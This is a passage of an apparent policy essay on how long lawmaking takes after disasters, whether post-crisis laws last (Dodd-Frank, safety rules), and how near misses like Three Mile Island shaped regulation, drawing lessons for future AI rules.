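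A long wait doesn't guarantee a good rule. FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) estimated that the certificate requirement would have cost $6.4 billion before the concessions, and could not identify any reduction in accidents from it. The agency expected safety benefits only from the extra training it had added.

The wait after the Washington collision could be longer still. The House bill gives aircraft owners until 31 December 2031 to install the equipment, according to DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026). If the final law keeps that date, owners will not have to comply until almost seven years after the collision.

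### Twelve disasters compared

The table compares the air accidents with the drug, mining, oil and nuclear cases. It lists an emergency step only where the date of a regulator's early action is well documented. It lists one main requirement for each law because different parts of a law often take effect at different times.

| Disaster | Emergency step | Law signed | Enactment lag | When a main requirement took effect |
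|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monongah mine, 6 Dec 1907 | – | 16 May 1910 | 29 months | July 1910 (Bureau of Mines opens) |
| Elixir sulfanilamide, Oct 1937 | Oct 1937 (seizures) | 25 June 1938 | 8 months | At once (safety of new drugs) |
| Grand Canyon, 30 June 1956 | – | 23 Aug 1958 | 26 months | 31 Dec 1958 (FAA opens) |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn in Germany Nov 1961 | – | 10 Oct 1962 | 10 months | At once (proof that new drugs work) |
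| Farmington mine, 20 Nov 1968 | – | 30 Dec 1969 | 13 months | March 1970 (safety standards) |
| Scotia mine, 9 March 1976 | – | 9 Nov 1977 | 20 months | March 1978 (new enforcement agency) |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | – | 26 Sept 1986 (treaties adopted) | 5 months | 27 Oct 1986 (duty to notify) |
| Exxon Valdez, 24 March 1989 | – | 18 Aug 1990 | 17 months | 2015 (end of the double-hull phase-in) |
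| Sago mine, 2 Jan 2006 | March 2006 (emergency rule) | 15 June 2006 | 5 months | Mid-2009 (wireless communications) |
| Colgan Air, 12 Feb 2009 | 24 June 2009 (Call to Action) | 1 Aug 2010 | 18 months | 1 Aug 2013 (pilot qualifications) |
| 737 MAX, 29 Oct 2018 and 10 March 2019 | 13 March 2019 (grounding) | 27 Dec 2020 | 26 months | Dec 2022 (cockpit alerts in new designs) |
| Washington, 29 Jan 2025 | 31 Jan 2025 (helicopter limits) | None by 18 Nov 2026 | Over 21 months | 31 Dec 2031 (House bill) |

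Neither adding the Chernobyl treaties to the ten American laws nor measuring the 737 MAX lag from the second crash changes the median much. The implementation lags vary much more. Congress could create an agency or change the conditions for approving a drug within months. Requirements to install equipment took years, because somebody had to design, buy and fit it. An AI law that made companies report accidents could therefore take effect much sooner than one that required safeguards nobody had built.

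### Counting the cases still waiting

The 17-month median leaves out the disasters that no law followed, and it also leaves out the Washington collision. The collision is a censored case because Congress may or may not still pass a law in response, so the lag is known only to be longer than 21 months.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can use this partial information. A small example combines the ten American laws in the table with five disasters that have no matching law. Four are mine explosions that were not followed within three years by any of the main federal mining laws: Stag Canon (1913), Finley (1970), Jim Walter Resources (2001) and Upper Big Branch (2010). The fifth is the Washington collision. Observation stops after three years for every case except Washington, where it stops after nearly 22 months.

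Seven of the 15 disasters were followed by a law within 20 months, which leaves eight, or 53%, without one. The Washington case then drops out and counts as neither a success nor a failure, which leaves seven cases under observation. Two of those seven got a law at about 26 months, so the share still without one falls to five sevenths of 53%, or 38%.

| Months since the disaster | Cases under observation | What happened | Estimated share still without a law |
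|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 15 | Seven laws passed | 53% |
| 22 | 8 | Observation of the Washington case ended | 53% |
| 26 | 7 | Two laws passed | 38% |
| 29 | 5 | One law passed | 30% |
| 36 | 4 | Observation of the other cases ended | 30% |

The median time to a law, the point at which the share of disasters without one falls below half, is now 26 months instead of 17. An estimated 30% of the disasters still have no law after three years. This method, called Kaplan–Meier, assumes that a case that drops out has the same prospects as those that remain. The Washington case probably has better prospects than most, since both chambers have passed bills, but it is only one of 15 cases.

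The choice of cases matters far more. The example's ten successes and five failures do not reflect the real proportions, even roughly. Of the American coal mine disasters since 1970, 81% were not followed by a main federal law within two years, compared with 53% in the example. The median wait for coal mining was therefore longer than two years. If more than half the disasters in a group never lead to a law, there is no median wait. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of a law within a stated time, and use the 17-month figure only for how long laws take when they do pass.

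### What shortens and lengthens the wait

A draft helps most when the main parties have already agreed on it. In 1958 Congress could act within three months because Curtis had published his plan a year earlier and the Commerce and Defense Departments were willing to give up some of their powers. The FAA's 2009 proposal on crew training was also ready in advance, but airlines opposed it, and it stalled for years.

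An existing agency shortens the first wait, as the helicopter restrictions show, and may also shorten the last wait. But the agency can miss its deadlines, so a statute that takes effect automatically gives some protection against delay.

Organised victims' families can keep legislators working on a bill after most of the public has lost interest. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the work on the Senate bill, said it would not exist without the families of the Washington victims (Lynch, 2025, *Senate Panel OKs ROTOR Act with ADS-B In Mandate*). More than a year later, the families organised the event outside the Capitol where Cruz announced the agreement with the House. Politicians have good reasons to praise bereaved families, so Cruz's statement is weak evidence of how much difference the families made. The House also rejected the Senate bill even though the families preferred it.

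Congress can pass safety provisions by attaching them to a bill it has to pass anyway. It put the Colgan provisions in the act that extended the FAA's expiring taxes and powers, and the 737 MAX law in a large year-end spending package. Few members want to shut down air traffic control or the government over a dispute about safety rules. The oil spill bill had a similar advantage in 1990, because the tax to pay for its fund depended on Congress meeting a deadline.

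An inquiry can delay a bill or add support for it. The NTSB approved 50 recommendations about a year after the Washington collision, when the Senate had already passed its bill. House opponents then argued that the bill did too little about the causes of the crash, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the two chambers had to negotiate over a broader one. The Army finished its own investigation in May 2026, but the report became public only in October. It recommended that Army helicopters carry ADS-B In over crowded cities, which strengthened the Senate's side, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

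Lawsuits matter mostly after a law has passed. The FAA issued new limits on pilots' working hours in December 2011 but left out cargo airlines. A cargo pilots' union sued that month, and the case lasted until 2016, when the union lost. The limits for passenger airlines took effect in the meantime, so the lawsuit prolonged the dispute over whether to cover cargo airlines but didn't stop the rule.

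There is only thin evidence that divided government delays legislation. Four of the ten American laws passed while the president's party did not control both chambers of Congress, and their median lag was about 21 months. The median for the other six was 14 months. Republicans have held the White House and both chambers since the Washington collision, and adding that censored case to the six raises their median to about 18 months. The main dispute over the Washington bill has been between the Senate and the House, and between aviation regulators and the military. If they don't settle it before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

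## Whether laws passed after disasters last

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to protect borrowers. The bureau still exists in law, but in February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work, and that July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. A researcher who measured whether laws last by counting only repeals would miss both changes.

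Rollback takes several forms, and every way of measuring it has a drawback.

| Form of rollback | What a researcher can count | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Acts that cancel an earlier law | Misses every other form |
| Amendment | Later acts that change the law | Many amendments strengthen a law |
| Court ruling | Provisions that judges strike down | Misses rules that agencies soften for fear of a lawsuit |
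| Failure to write rules | Missed deadlines and rules never issued | A late rule may still be strict |
| Underfunding | Budget and inspectors per regulated site | Inspectors may become more productive |
| Non-enforcement | Inspections, fines and prosecutions | Fines also fall when companies behave better |

Dodd-Frank alone provides examples of most of these. It required regulators to restrict bankers' bonuses that reward risk-taking, and by 2018 they had drafted elaborate rules but adopted none, according to *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018). A federal appeals court struck down another rule, which would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, because the regulator had not properly analysed the rule's costs and benefits.

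### How long American laws survive

Important laws are rarely repealed outright. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 in each two-year Congress. The repeals came in bursts, mostly when a united party had just taken control after a long time in opposition, as Republicans had in 1995. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that, under those conditions, a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity roughly tripled the predicted chance of repeal.

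Ragusa writes in *Undoing Past Policies* that a law is most at risk of repeal in its first ten years, and that the risk then falls sharply. By then, companies and citizens who benefit from the law have usually organised to defend it. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly.

Ragusa also thought the clean energy subsidies in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024, because many Republican districts benefited from them. In July 2025 that Congress ended many of the subsidies early by amending the tax code, which Ragusa had warned was a way to undo a law without repealing it. A forecaster who relied on the low rate of repeal would still have been too confident that the subsidies would last.

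Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell used a broader measure, recording when federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 ended or changed substantially. The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised their results in a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center. Each year during its first ten years, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, including a 1% chance of ending outright. At those rates, between 34% and 40% of programmes would end or change substantially within a decade, but fewer than 10% would end outright. About 15% ended within 20 years.

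These were spending programmes, whose recipients have a reason to defend them. Safety rules usually impose large costs on a few companies and give each member of the public a small benefit, so they may well be less durable. But some of the changes recorded in the data were probably improvements.

Research on amendments has the same ambiguity. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long significant federal laws lasted before Congress amended them. Laws lasted longer if, when they passed, one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, and if the House and Senate were ideologically close. Laws that drew more opposing votes were amended sooner, as Patashnik and Zelizer note in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013). Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments that strengthened a law as well as those that weakened it, so an early amendment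 in their data doesn't necessarily mean that a law was rolled back.

These findings supported conflicting predictions about whether Dodd-Frank would last. Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers in 2010, which should have made the law last. But almost no Republicans voted for it, and Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that mainly one party supported. Patashnik and Zelizer warned in 2013 that once the stock market had recovered, opponents would find it easier to call the law an outdated response to an old crisis.

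### Dodd-Frank and Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018 Congress passed a law that relaxed Dodd-Frank, with votes from both parties. Dodd-Frank had required stricter supervision of any bank with at least $50 billion in assets. The new law raised this threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how strictly to treat banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve loosened many of the requirements for banks in that range. Coffee wrote in 2018 that $50 billion had probably been too low but that $250 billion might be too high.

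Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and they lost value as rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and regulators closed it the next day.

The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first and its supervisors second. But it concluded that the looser rules, and a shift towards less assertive supervision, had made it harder to intervene. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold more assets that it could sell quickly. The review estimated that the bank would have fallen 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

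Defenders of the 2018 law reply that supervisors already knew about many of the bank's problems. The supervisors had 31 open warnings about the bank but did not force it to fix the problems in time. The Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, mostly assumed that interest rates would fall, so stricter testing might have missed the main danger. No ordinary liquidity rule prepares a bank to lose a quarter of its deposits in a day.

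The old rules would probably have forced the bank to strengthen its finances, or at least given supervisors a firmer basis for acting, but nobody can show that either would have saved it. The 2018 law was also not the only cause of the looser rules, because it left the Federal Reserve free to keep stricter ones.

### Coffee and Romano on laws made in a crisis

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the Columbia law professor John Coffee (2012) describes Dodd-Frank as one turn of a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In his account, ambitious politicians organise angry but scattered investors after a crash and win a reform. Public anger then fades, half-hearted implementation and weak enforcement follow, and eventually the legislature cuts the law back. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, he argues that this happens because a few banks that each stand to lose billions will organise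 better than millions of depositors who each stand to lose a little.

The cycle has no regular length, which limits its use for forecasting. Coffee traces it to the Bubble Act of 1720, which restricted forming companies in Britain and stayed in force for more than a century. The American banking and securities laws of the 1930s lasted about 50 years before serious loosening began, while the loosening of Dodd-Frank began within a few years. Coffee suggests that the earlier laws lasted longer because the 1929 crash produced more vivid villains, whose offences matched the reforms more closely. Europe passed less ambitious rules after 2008 but had not weakened them by 2018. He attributes this to the European Union's divided politics, in which opponents of a law cannot gain control through a single election.

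Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, worries instead that flawed laws last too long. Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that legislators in a financial crisis have to be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong. As Kingdon would expect, they adopt ready-made proposals, often designed for other problems, so mistakes are inevitable. Congress is then slow to correct them. For example, Congress took eleven years to make fairly small revisions to a 1977 anti-bribery law.

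Romano proposes a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it after a review. Romano would also let regulators grant exemptions and try out alternatives on a small scale.

Romano and Coffee disagree even about how quickly the same requirement was cut back. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals, led to expensive audits of companies' internal controls. Romano points out that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies. Coffee says the requirement was cut back quickly, because he also counts the audit regulator's decision to relax its own standard. The low rate of repeal confirms Romano's point that the text of a statute is hard to change, but Coffee's account better explains how the rules and enforcement that give the text its force can weaken without a vote.

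His account also suggests a serious objection to sunset clauses. Supporters of an expiring law would have to win a second vote after most people had forgotten the crisis, while opponents would only have to block it. In the Niskanen interview, Patashnik advised putting early expiry dates on programmes whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal, and making programmes with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible. Most safety rules have scattered beneficiaries. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would still reveal mistakes, but the law would stay in force if Congress did nothing.

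### Drilling, train brakes and chemical plants

Regulators can reverse their own rules without asking Congress if they follow the required procedure and give adequate reasons. Three American safety rules show how much this matters.

The Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and caused an enormous oil spill. The Interior Department took six years to issue its main rule on controlling wells, which set stricter requirements for blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. In May 2019, under a new president, the department loosened the rule. It dropped a plan to have government-approved organisations verify equipment and relaxed the requirements for monitoring wells from shore. It left about four fifths of the provisions unchanged, and in 2023 it restored some of those it had changed.

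The train brake rule was repealed before its first deadline. In July 2013 a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and several oil trains derailed and burned in the United States over the following months. In May 2015 the Transportation Department ordered railways to fit certain long trains carrying flammable liquids with electronically controlled brakes, which stop all the cars at almost the same moment. The first deadline was in 2021. Railways objected to the cost, and in December 2015 Congress told the department to study the brakes again and repeal the requirement if its costs exceeded its benefits. The department repealed it in September 2018. The Associated Press then found that the department had left out more than $100 million in possible benefits. Officials admitted the mistake but said it did not change the result.

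Many people blamed this repeal when a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. The rule would not have applied to that train because it carried mixed freight. Silicon Valley Bank's failure is better evidence that a rollback did harm, since the old requirements would have applied to the bank.

The chemical plant rule has changed with almost every president. A fertiliser warehouse in West, Texas, exploded in April 2013 and killed 15 people. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its response in January 2017, a week before President Obama left office. The response required outside audits after accidents and made some plants consider safer chemicals or processes. The Trump administration postponed the rule, a court threw out the postponement in August 2018, and the EPA rescinded most of the accident prevention requirements in December 2019.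 The Biden administration restored and extended them in March 2024 but gave plants until 2027 to comply with most of them. The EPA announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the new version, and in 2026 proposed dropping many of the requirements.

Even the strictest version of the rule didn't cover ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that exploded in West. Federal investigators announced in 2016 that someone had started the fire deliberately, so opponents could also argue that the rule would not have prevented the disaster that led to it.

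### Drug approval and aviation safety

The 1962 drug amendments have held up much better. Companies still have to prove that a new drug works, even though Congress has changed American drug law so many times since then that a count of amendments would make the law look unstable. In 1997, for example, Congress let the FDA accept one good clinical trial with supporting evidence in some cases, where the agency had usually wanted two.

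The FDA also applied the requirement to drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and found more than 1,000 products ineffective. Companies had strong reasons to accept the requirement. They built research departments around clinical trials, and proof that a drug worked helped them persuade doctors to prescribe it. Patashnik argues that reforms last when people make hard-to-reverse investments that depend on them. Drug makers that had already paid for trials would gain little by letting cheaper, untested competitors into the market.

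Federal control of aviation safety has lasted since 1958 and survived airline deregulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled fares and routes and protected established airlines from competition. Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978 and abolished the board at the end of 1984, but left safety with the FAA. Airlines had fought over fares, but they all needed passengers to believe that flying was safe.

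Even so, some aviation rules have weakened. The law that followed the 737 MAX crashes required a modern cockpit alert system in planes certified after December 2022. When that deadline came, Boeing had not finished certifying two versions of the MAX, so Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing add other safety features.

The pilot experience requirement that followed the Colgan crash has lasted longer. Regional airlines complained that it made pilots hard to find, and in 2023 their supporters in the House tried to let more simulator time count towards the 1,500 hours. Pilots' unions and the victims' families fought the change, and Congress left the requirement unchanged when it renewed the FAA's powers in May 2024. Given the FAA's own doubts about its benefits, the requirement probably survived more because these groups defended it than because it worked.

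### The loosening of nuclear licensing

American nuclear regulation became much stricter in the 1970s and after Three Mile Island. The federal government began to loosen it decades later, without any dramatic event. In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate had passed by 88 votes to 2. The act cut licensing fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to work more efficiently. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026.

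Faster licensing need not make reactors more dangerous, and some of the old delays probably didn't make them safer. Both parties backed faster licensing because they wanted more electricity, partly for AI data centres, and many people concerned about climate change had come to support nuclear power. In September 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island announced plans to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft. Coffee's cycle doesn't quite fit, because the public had not simply lost interest. Nuclear power had become more valuable, so strict control seemed to sacrifice more.

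### What the lasting rules had in common

| Law or rule | Adopted | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety powers | August 1958 | Still in force |
| Proof that new drugs work | October 1962 | Still in force, with some flexibility |
| Dodd-Frank Act | July 2010 | Congress raised the main threshold in 2018 |
| Pilot experience requirement | August 2010 | Still in force |
| Train brake rule | May 2015 | The department repealed it in 2018, before the first deadline |
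| Offshore well-control rule | April 2016 | The department loosened it in 2019 and partly restored it in 2023 |
| Chemical plant rule | January 2017 | The EPA rescinded most of it in 2019, restored it in 2024 and proposed new cuts in 2026 |

All three rules that agencies reversed depended on the agency's own decision. For the rules that lasted, Congress had written the core into statute. Congress can still weaken a statute, as it did with Dodd-Frank, but that law's opponents needed almost eight years and votes from both parties to raise the threshold.

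Delay made the agency rules easier to remove. The Interior Department took six years to write its well-control rule and the EPA almost four to write its chemical plant rule, so both were new when a president who opposed them took office. Long compliance periods added to the risk. Railways that had already bought the new brakes would have had less to gain from repeal, but most had no reason to buy them so early. Maltzman and Shipan similarly argue, in a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, that companies will not spend money complying with a law they expect to disappear. American tankers already have double hulls, and nobody is likely to rebuild the fleet with single hulls even if Congress repeals that part of the Oil Pollution Act.

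The rules that lasted also had defenders who stayed organised after the public lost interest, such as pilots' unions and the FDA's own scientists. Residents near chemical plants have advocates too, but those advocates have less money and less influence in Congress.

Because there are only seven cases, and their outcomes were known in advance, nobody can say which of these features matters most. But the cases suggest that some AI rules would last longer than others. If a law required outside experts to test powerful systems before release, testing firms with an interest in keeping the law would emerge, and AI companies would build their schedules around it. Few businesses would depend on a limit on the computing power used to train AI, and as AI improved, companies could make more money by getting the limit lifted.

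## Near misses and accidents that killed nobody

Most of the laws described so far followed deaths or visible damage, such as an oil slick shown on television. A warning about AI might involve neither, and legislators would have only experts' descriptions of what could have happened. The best-documented case of this kind is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which led to many new safety requirements but little legislation.

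### The accident and the evacuation

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the cooling system of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut down automatically, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that no gauge showed how much water covered the reactor core. The operators didn't realise that the core was losing water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, though engineers didn't establish this until the late 1980s.

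Very little radiation escaped. The two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. In 1997 researchers at the University of North Carolina argued that the accident had nevertheless raised rates of leukaemia and lung cancer. A later study of 32,135 people who lived within five miles of the plant found no consistent evidence of extra deaths.

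The public alarm was far greater than the dose warranted. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people in all, but about 140,000 people left. Roughly 42,000 of them left after the Associated Press reported on the Saturday evening that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode within two days. The report was a false alarm because the bubble contained no oxygen. In his 2004 history *Three Mile Island*, the NRC's historian, J. Samuel Walker, suggests that many people confused a hydrogen explosion with a hydrogen bomb. In a poll that April, 66% of Americans believed that a failed nuclear plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", up from 39% four years earlier.

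Other circumstances helped make the accident famous. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and the company that covers it up, had opened 12 days before. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that there was little other news that week and that the accident took up 40% of the television networks' evening coverage. An accident at an experimental Army reactor in Idaho killed three men in 1961 but attracted far less attention.

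### Inquiries, new rules and an industry inspectorate

President Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, visited Three Mile Island four days after the accident and soon appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission had six months to report. The White House deliberately chose members without strong views for or against nuclear power.

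The Kemeny Commission reported on 30 October 1979. It concluded that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. It criticised the operators' training, the layout of the control room and the belief, shared by the industry and the NRC, that safety was a matter of hardware. A proposal to stop issuing construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commission. Carter's staff endorsed 38 of the commission's 44 recommendations. They opposed its plan to replace the NRC's commissioners with a single administrator, and Carter instead appointed a new chairman and gave the position more power.

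The NRC had already suspended new licences while it worked out what to change. It set up a dedicated telephone line between every plant and NRC headquarters, put more inspectors at the plants and tightened the licensing requirements for senior operators, who now needed more simulator training. In August 1980 it issued a rule requiring a satisfactory emergency plan for any new operating licence. The rule came almost 17 months after the accident, about as long as Congress later took to legislate after the Exxon Valdez spill.

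The companies that ran reactors moved faster. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, rates them and puts pressure on the managers of bad ones. They had realised that a serious accident at one plant could ruin all of them, and they also hoped to limit the NRC's role in management. In 1987, after learning that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty, the NRC closed the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the owner's board to replace its chief executive. According to the newsletter The Option Space, INPO also became the model for an international association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl.

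American reactors became more reliable. They ran at 50% to 60% of capacity in the 1970s and at about 70% a decade later, and emergency shutdowns became less common from the mid-1980s. The NRC credits the new requirements with a significant improvement in safety, but the Effective Altruism Forum post argues that the NRC still lacked the technical knowledge to regulate well and that INPO achieved more. The credit is hard to divide because the NRC and INPO began work on the problem at about the same time, and INPO was partly a response to the threat of stricter federal rules.

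### The decline in reactor orders

Orders for nuclear plants in the United States had collapsed before the accident, although it is also famous for ending their construction. American utilities ordered 106 reactors from 1971 to 1973, but only 11 from 1975 to 1978. The oil crisis of 1973 had raised fuel prices and worsened inflation, which made it expensive to borrow for a plant that would take many years to build. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than the utilities had expected. By late 1975 they had postponed 122 of their 191 nuclear projects and cancelled nine.

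Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the Three Mile Island accident did far more damage than this history suggests. They compared the United States with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before 1979. They estimate that without the accident, the country could have had about 200 more reactors today. They also note that utilities cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.

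The estimate of 200 is hard to believe. Reactors take so long to build that construction in the late 1970s still reflected orders from the boom years, so a slump that had already begun can easily go unnoticed in a comparison based on construction. Poberejsky and Gex also calculate that the country would have ended up with nearly five times its present generating capacity, but utilities were cancelling plants in the 1970s because they expected to have too much capacity.

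Their figures on cancellations deserve more weight. About 60% of all American reactor cancellations came after the accident, and abandoning a half-built reactor is much more expensive than abandoning a plan. The NRC's new requirements added to the cost of unfinished plants, but so did interest rates, which rose to record levels in the early 1980s for unrelated reasons. Csereklyei's study could not separate these causes either. The accident probably turned a slump into a halt. Even so, utilities finished many of the reactors they had under construction, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990.

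### Why Congress did so little

In Birkland's account, the accident's intangible effects had little influence in a field that was already polarised. By 1979 the opponents of nuclear power included the Sierra Club, which had 140,000 members, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. They had been fighting the industry over reactor safety for most of the decade.

Polls did not clearly favor either side, and a member of Congress could have cited them in support of almost any position. In one survey, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after the accident, but in another it fell only from 57% to 52%. In a third, 65% opposed closing all the existing reactors.

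Senators argued mainly about emergency plans. If the NRC required a state plan before licensing a reactor, a state could block the reactor by refusing to write one. In July 1979 supporters of nuclear power tried to let the NRC write the plans itself. They lost three times by narrow margins because other senators thought this would intrude on the states' responsibilities. The fear of a veto proved justified at Shoreham on Long Island, where a utility spent more than $5 billion on a reactor that never entered commercial service, largely because the county and state governments refused to help plan an evacuation.

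Congress did pass some provisions in June 1980, in a bill that authorised the NRC's budget. One raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000. The old limits had forced the NRC to reduce its fine for the accident from $725,000 to $155,000.

Polarisation can't be the whole explanation, because oil spill politics was polarised too. Congress also had less reason to legislate on reactors, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could already change training, equipment and emergency planning by itself. The binding rules that followed Three Mile Island were among the stronger responses to any American accident of the period, though a researcher who counted only statutes would classify the accident as a near-failure as a focusing event.

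### Why people learn less from near misses

The NRC could have acted on the same problem 18 months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, as Three Mile Island did. An operator noticed and closed a backup valve, and nothing serious happened. That year the engineer Carlyle Michelson wrote a report explaining how operators could misread the water level in the way they later did at Three Mile Island. The manufacturer and the NRC both received drafts. According to Walker, neither took effective action or warned other plants, and the Kemeny Commission concluded that a warning could have prevented the accident.

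Psychological experiments suggest why organisations make this mistake. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, first asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager in charge of a space mission. The mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and escaped failure by luck in a third. The lucky manager had made no better decisions than the unsuccessful one, but participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

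In further experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, participants controlled a simulated rover on Mars and decided whether to drive it through bad weather. Everyone received the same data on how often such conditions caused a failure. Some also read a paragraph about earlier drives that had ended safely, and they were more likely to take the risk. The same probability of failure worried them less, although they had not concluded that failure was less likely.

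Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a storm's chance of wrecking the rover is either 10% or 50%, and considers the two equally likely. After three safe drives through such storms, she should be about 85% confident that the lower figure is right. In the experiments, though, participants already had data on the failure rate, so a few lucky drives gave them little new information. Nobody has a reliable failure rate for a new technology such as AI, so it will be harder to tell justified reassurance from complacency.

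How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published experiments on hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. They found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (quoted in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*), and more precautions when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. They call the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". A family whose house survives a hurricane untouched may decide it is safe to stay next time, but may decide to leave if a tree crushed their car. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, reports that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

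Behaviour outside the laboratory is less consistent. Dillon-Merrill's *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* discusses research on South Carolina, where two hurricanes threatened the coast in 1996 and both missed. The first false alarm had little effect on whether residents left before the second hurricane. Governments, unlike most households, also employ specialists to study close calls. But some participants in the 2008 experiments worked for NASA or its contractors, and NASA managers made a similar mistake on the job. Foam had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster before it fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

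### Nuclear war scares

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 was a near miss on a much larger scale. One American pilot died when Soviet forces shot down his plane, but the public on both sides understood that the confrontation could have ended in nuclear war. During the crisis, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

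The hotline dealt directly with a danger the crisis had exposed, and Kennedy could agree to it without a vote in Congress. The crisis deserves less credit for the test ban, because negotiators had been working on one since 1958 and the public was already worried about radioactive fallout. The treaty allowed underground testing and did not reduce either side's arsenal. The Option Space describes both agreements as a basis for later arms control, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, though six years of other events also contributed to that treaty.

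One of the most dangerous moments of the crisis could not have influenced either agreement, because hardly anyone knew about it until 2002. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the submarine's captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

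False alarms in missile warning systems are a closer comparison. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into a live American warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. Journalists quickly found out, two senators investigated, and the military built a separate centre for testing its warning software.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The Soviet government kept the incident secret until after the Cold War, so there was no public pressure for change anywhere, though engineers may well have fixed the fault in private. Secrecy also prevents anyone from counting similar incidents, and those that led to no change are the least likely to come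 to light.

### Anthrax, smallpox and a pause in virus research

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that about 75 of its staff in Atlanta might have been exposed to live anthrax, because a laboratory had failed to kill the bacteria before sending them to colleagues. On 1 July a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a government storeroom in Maryland. Ten days later the CDC disclosed that it had accidentally sent another laboratory a sample containing a deadly strain of bird flu. Nobody fell ill in any of these incidents. The CDC closed the two laboratories that had made the anthrax and bird flu errors and temporarily stopped shipments from its high-security laboratories.

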